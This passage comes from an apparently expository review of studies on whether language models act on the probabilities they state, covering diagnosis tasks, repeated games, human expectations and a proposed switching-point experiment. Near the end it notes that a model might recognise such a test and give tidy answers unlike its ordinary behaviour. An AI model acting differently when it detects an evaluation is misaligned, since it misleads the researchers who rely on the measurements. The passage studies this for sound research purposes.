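So for the first three models, the stated probability captured most of what their actions revealed. The results varied widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. Knowing the action reduced the error by 16 per cent for heart disease but by only 2 per cent for fever. For diabetes, it reduced the error by about 30 per cent with Llama and by less than 1 per cent with each of the others.

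The models did better on the second test. In nine of the 16 combinations γ was clearly above zero, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition. The diabetes results were again unusual: γ averaged just 0.010. A model that gives nearly every patient the same diagnosis would score close to zero on both measures, so a small discrepancy on the first test doesn't always show that the stated belief guides the action.

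The same models often broke the rules of probability. The chance that a patient is ill should equal the average of the chance if they have a given symptom and the chance if they don't, weighted by how likely the symptom is. The models' answers were usually further from this than a simple statistical program's, and no model was consistently best.

In all four tasks, the uncertainty is about facts that don't depend on what the model expects, such as the cause of a child's fever. A partner's choice, however, may depend on what the partner expects the model to do. The two tests could still apply to coordination if θ were the partner's choice, but a failure would be harder to interpret. Suppose two models both tend to join when that option is listed first, and neither accounts for this when stating a probability. Whether one model joins then predicts whether the other does, even among games with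 the same stated probability. The models would fail the first test because they share this habit, even if neither had any private insight into the other.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

A single stated probability may poorly measure a belief that affects many answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) therefore asked nine models 16 questions about each case and tested whether one hidden number, z, could account for all the answers.

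They used 500 cases in each of three areas: which patients to screen for kidney disease, which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result, and whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf was secretly a werewolf. Three of the 16 questions asked how likely the event was, in different formats. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to vote the player out. The other 12 asked for decisions under stated conditions, such as whether to accept a bet that gains r points if the player is a werewolf and loses 1 point if not. Someone who cares about average points should accept when the probability is at least

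1/(r + 1).

With r = 2, the threshold is one third. Other bets had gains of 4, 9 and 19 points, which lower the threshold to 20, 10 and 5 per cent. For each threshold, two more questions reworded the same choice. One stated the threshold, and the other gave the relative severity of the two possible mistakes.

Smolin and Wilder assume that the probability of saying yes to question j depends on z through

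logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j·logit(z), with β_j > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). They estimate α_j and β_j from one set of cases. For a new case, they infer z from some of the answers and use it to predict the others. If the model's answers had no common source, the predictions would fail.

For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder tested them on a form of question or a subject area left out when fitting the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable. Representing the belief with two numbers instead of one made no detectable difference.

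Surprisingly, for the best models, the answer to a direct question about probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the answers combined. These models also treated equivalent decisions alike. Weaker models often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make the same choice worded differently, which could reflect inconsistency or risk aversion.

A model's belief may also vary from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times and state a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So if an experimenter asks for a belief in one conversation and an action in another, the model may act on a somewhat different belief from the one it stated.

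Werewolf involves other agents, but the question was about a role the game assigned before play began, so the bet does not depend on what the other player does next or expects of the model. This is still the closest published work to a switching-point test, because the odds vary while the event stays the same.

### Predictions that models do not use

Results from games are less encouraging. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and other models play the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. If they match, one gets 10 and the other 7. Otherwise, both get nothing. In one test, the partner was a simple program that switched options every round, as people often do to take turns getting the better payoff.

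GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in all ten rounds, so it matched its partner, which alternated between the two options, only half the time. GPT-4 earned 50 points and the partner earned 35. Each would have earned 85 if GPT-4 had followed the partner's alternation. Changing the names of the options, or replacing points with dollars or coins, made no difference. Akata and colleagues report that the problem was not an inability to predict the partner.

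GPT-4 coordinated better when it was prompted to predict its partner's next move before choosing its own. In games with people, the same prompt also improved coordination, and more participants thought they were playing with a person. Asking a model for its belief just before it acts can therefore change the action. Researchers who want to know how a model behaves without this prompting need to ask for its belief in a separate conversation, as Yamin and colleagues did.

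GPT-4 is an old model, but *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a similar gap in three other models. The study compared each model's play in repeated games with beliefs about the opponent that researchers decoded from the model's internal activity. Choosing the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95 per cent of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have achieved 96 per cent of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy. The models also made poor use of the beliefs they stated in words.

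A model's actions can match its stated beliefs by chance. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tests models on games with hidden information, where a random move is a best response half the time in a simplified form of poker but only 12 per cent of the time in Liar's Dice. In games where the models' moves depended on the situation, Qwen's moves fitted its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral's 17 points more often, and OLMo's slightly less often. The stated beliefs were also far from equilibrium beliefs, though these are the right standard only if the opponent plays the equilibrium.

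It isn't clear why beliefs explain actions so much better in Smolin and Wilder's study. The strongest models they tested are newer, and their questions state the decision rule or the payoffs of a single choice. In a game, the model must also work out which action is best given its prediction.

### What people expect of language models

People also have trouble acting on their beliefs about others, and they seem to hold different beliefs about language models than about one another. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an experiment in which 72 students played a guessing game in groups of three. Each player chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number was closest to two thirds of the average won £3. A player who expects the others to choose low numbers should choose a low one too, and in equilibrium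 everyone chooses 0.

The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The number choosing 0 rose from 3 to 11. Six of those 11 said the models could reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone could share the prize.

The students overestimated the two models, which were early versions even at the time of the experiment in April 2024. Both models had chosen 50. The mistake did not hurt the students' results, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50.

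All the students played against people first, so some of the difference may be due to practice. In the three sessions where this version of the game was not the first task, the averages differed by only 4 points, which could be chance. Barak and Costa-Gomes also asked the students to predict what other students would choose in a two-player version. Only 17 of the 72 had made choices that fitted their predictions, although 59 chose correctly in a nine-player version when they could see the other players' numbers. So people, as well as language models, can act in ways that don't fit their beliefs.

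The guessing game has a single winner unless there is a tie, so it doesn't show whether people would expect a language model to join them in a stag hunt. The students who expected cooperation might have been more willing to risk hunting stag with a model than with a person.

### A proposed switching-point test

No published study seems to have estimated a language model's certainty equivalent for a coordination game. Researchers continue to develop the method for people. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025), for example, cites work by Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland, who measured certainty equivalents for games given the actions participants had chosen. The following proposed design would adapt the method to models.

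A model answers an open question, such as naming a flower, and then learns that another developer's model has already answered the same question while trying to give a matching answer. It chooses between a sure reward of X points and a prize of R points that it receives only if the two answers match. The experimenter repeats the choice with different values of X, each time in a new conversation that includes the question and the model's answer. The switching point S is the sure reward at which the model takes each option half the time. If the model cares only about average points, S/R is the probability it assigns to a match.

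When Ballestero and colleagues asked different models to match each other's choices, the models succeeded 53 per cent of the time. A calibrated, risk-neutral model should therefore switch, on average, at 53 per cent of the prize, or 7.95 points for a 15-point prize.

The average alone would be a weak test, because a model could switch at 7.95 on every question without distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. Based on the answers in that experiment, two models would match about 88 per cent of the time on flowers and 30 per cent on months, so the switching points should be about 13.20 and 4.50. The switching point should also depend on the partner. On car makers, two models would match about 96 per cent of the time, but a person and a model would match only 23 per cent of the time. A model with accurate beliefs about both kinds of partner would therefore lower its switching point from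 14.40 to 3.45 when told that its partner was a person.

In this version, the partner has no sure reward, so the switching point reflects only doubt about matching. A second version would offer both models the same choice and pay the prize only if both gave up the sure reward and their answers agreed. If each model has a 53 per cent chance of matching the other, this is a threshold game with a prize worth 7.95 points on average. A model offered a sure 6 points should go for the prize only if it is at least 75 per cent confident that its partner will too. A model with the uniform belief would switch at a sure reward of about 3.98 points.

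Comparing the versions would separate the two kinds of doubt. Suppose a model switches at a sure reward of 7.95 when the partner has no choice, and at 4 when the partner has one. At 4, the model acts as if the partner had about a 50 per cent chance of going for the prize.

To keep risk aversion from affecting the result, the experimenter could replace the sure reward with lotteries for the same prize, a method that Heinemann and colleagues describe for human subjects. In another conversation, the model would directly state its probability of matching. For each question, the experimenter could then compare the stated probability, the probability implied by the model's choices and the actual rate of success.

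### Rewards, wording and recognition

A model does not receive the points, so its choices may show how it thinks a sensible player would answer rather than what it would do if something depended on the result. The size of these hypothetical payoffs still affects its choices, even when it shouldn't. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five commercial models in a game where multiplying every payoff by the same amount leaves the strategic problem unchanged. The models' rates of cooperation shifted substantially, sometimes in opposite directions for different models, and the effect depended on the language of the instructions.

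A switching-point test should therefore use several prize sizes, such as 1, 15 and 1,500 points. If S/R changes with the size of the prize, the choices don't measure a single probability. This should be less of a problem in the lottery version, because both options offer the same prize.

Wording can affect the success rate as well as the belief. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports that models matched 85 per cent of the time in a game with two options, but that this rate fell by 10.5 percentage points on average when the researchers shuffled the options. Adding explicit payoffs to the benchmark's realistic scenarios also made models play in a more self-interested way. Seeing a sure reward might therefore change how a model approaches the matching question, which is a good reason to ask the question before mentioning the reward. The experimenter should also measure the success rate again with the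 exact wording of the new test, since the 53 per cent comes from different instructions and mostly older models.

A model might also recognise the experiment. Published descriptions of threshold games give the cutoff formula, and a model that has learned it could produce neat switching points that are weak evidence of how it acts when nobody mentions probabilities. It might also have read which answers other models tend to give, but that would make its belief about them better informed, not false.

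One check is to hide the same kind of choice inside ordinary work, such as the coding agents' decision in the first section whether to convert to a new data format. The experimenter would vary the speed of the old format and note when an agent stops converting. If the agent stopped once the old format reached 50 per cent of the new one's speed, but in an openly described game with the same chance of success took the safe option only once it was worth 80 per cent of the prize, the game result would be a poor guide to the agent's behaviour at work.
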